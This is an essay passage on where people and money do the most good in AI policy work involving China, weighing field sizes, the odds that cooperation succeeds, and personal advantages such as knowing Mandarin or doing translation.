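Fewer people work on China than on technical AI safety or AI governance. 80,000 Hours' old estimates were a few hundred full-time researchers in the first field and somewhat under 1,000 people in the second. If returns fall in proportion to the number of people already at work, one more person adds ten times as much in a field of 100 as in a field of 1,000, provided that the two fields are equally important and equally likely to succeed. Building links to Beijing is probably less likely to succeed because it needs another government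 to cooperate, which could cancel much of the advantage of working in a smaller field.

Unrestricted money therefore looks better spent on American policy and technical research than on another general dialogue. The comparison is closer for small, specific projects, such as testing a sensor with Chinese engineers or funding one more year of a good dialogue that is about to close, because these cost little and have few other donors.

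People are less interchangeable than dollars. A machine-learning researcher who speaks fluent Mandarin and has old classmates at Tsinghua would waste a rare advantage by lobbying the California legislature. A Sacramento lawyer who speaks no Chinese is better suited to that work than to work in Beijing. Someone with the language but no contacts could translate. Jeffrey Ding, who runs a newsletter of translations, has pointed out that Western reporting on AI is quickly translated for Chinese readers, but much less is translated in the other direction. A translator can tell an American official what a Chinese standard requires with little risk of revealing secrets.
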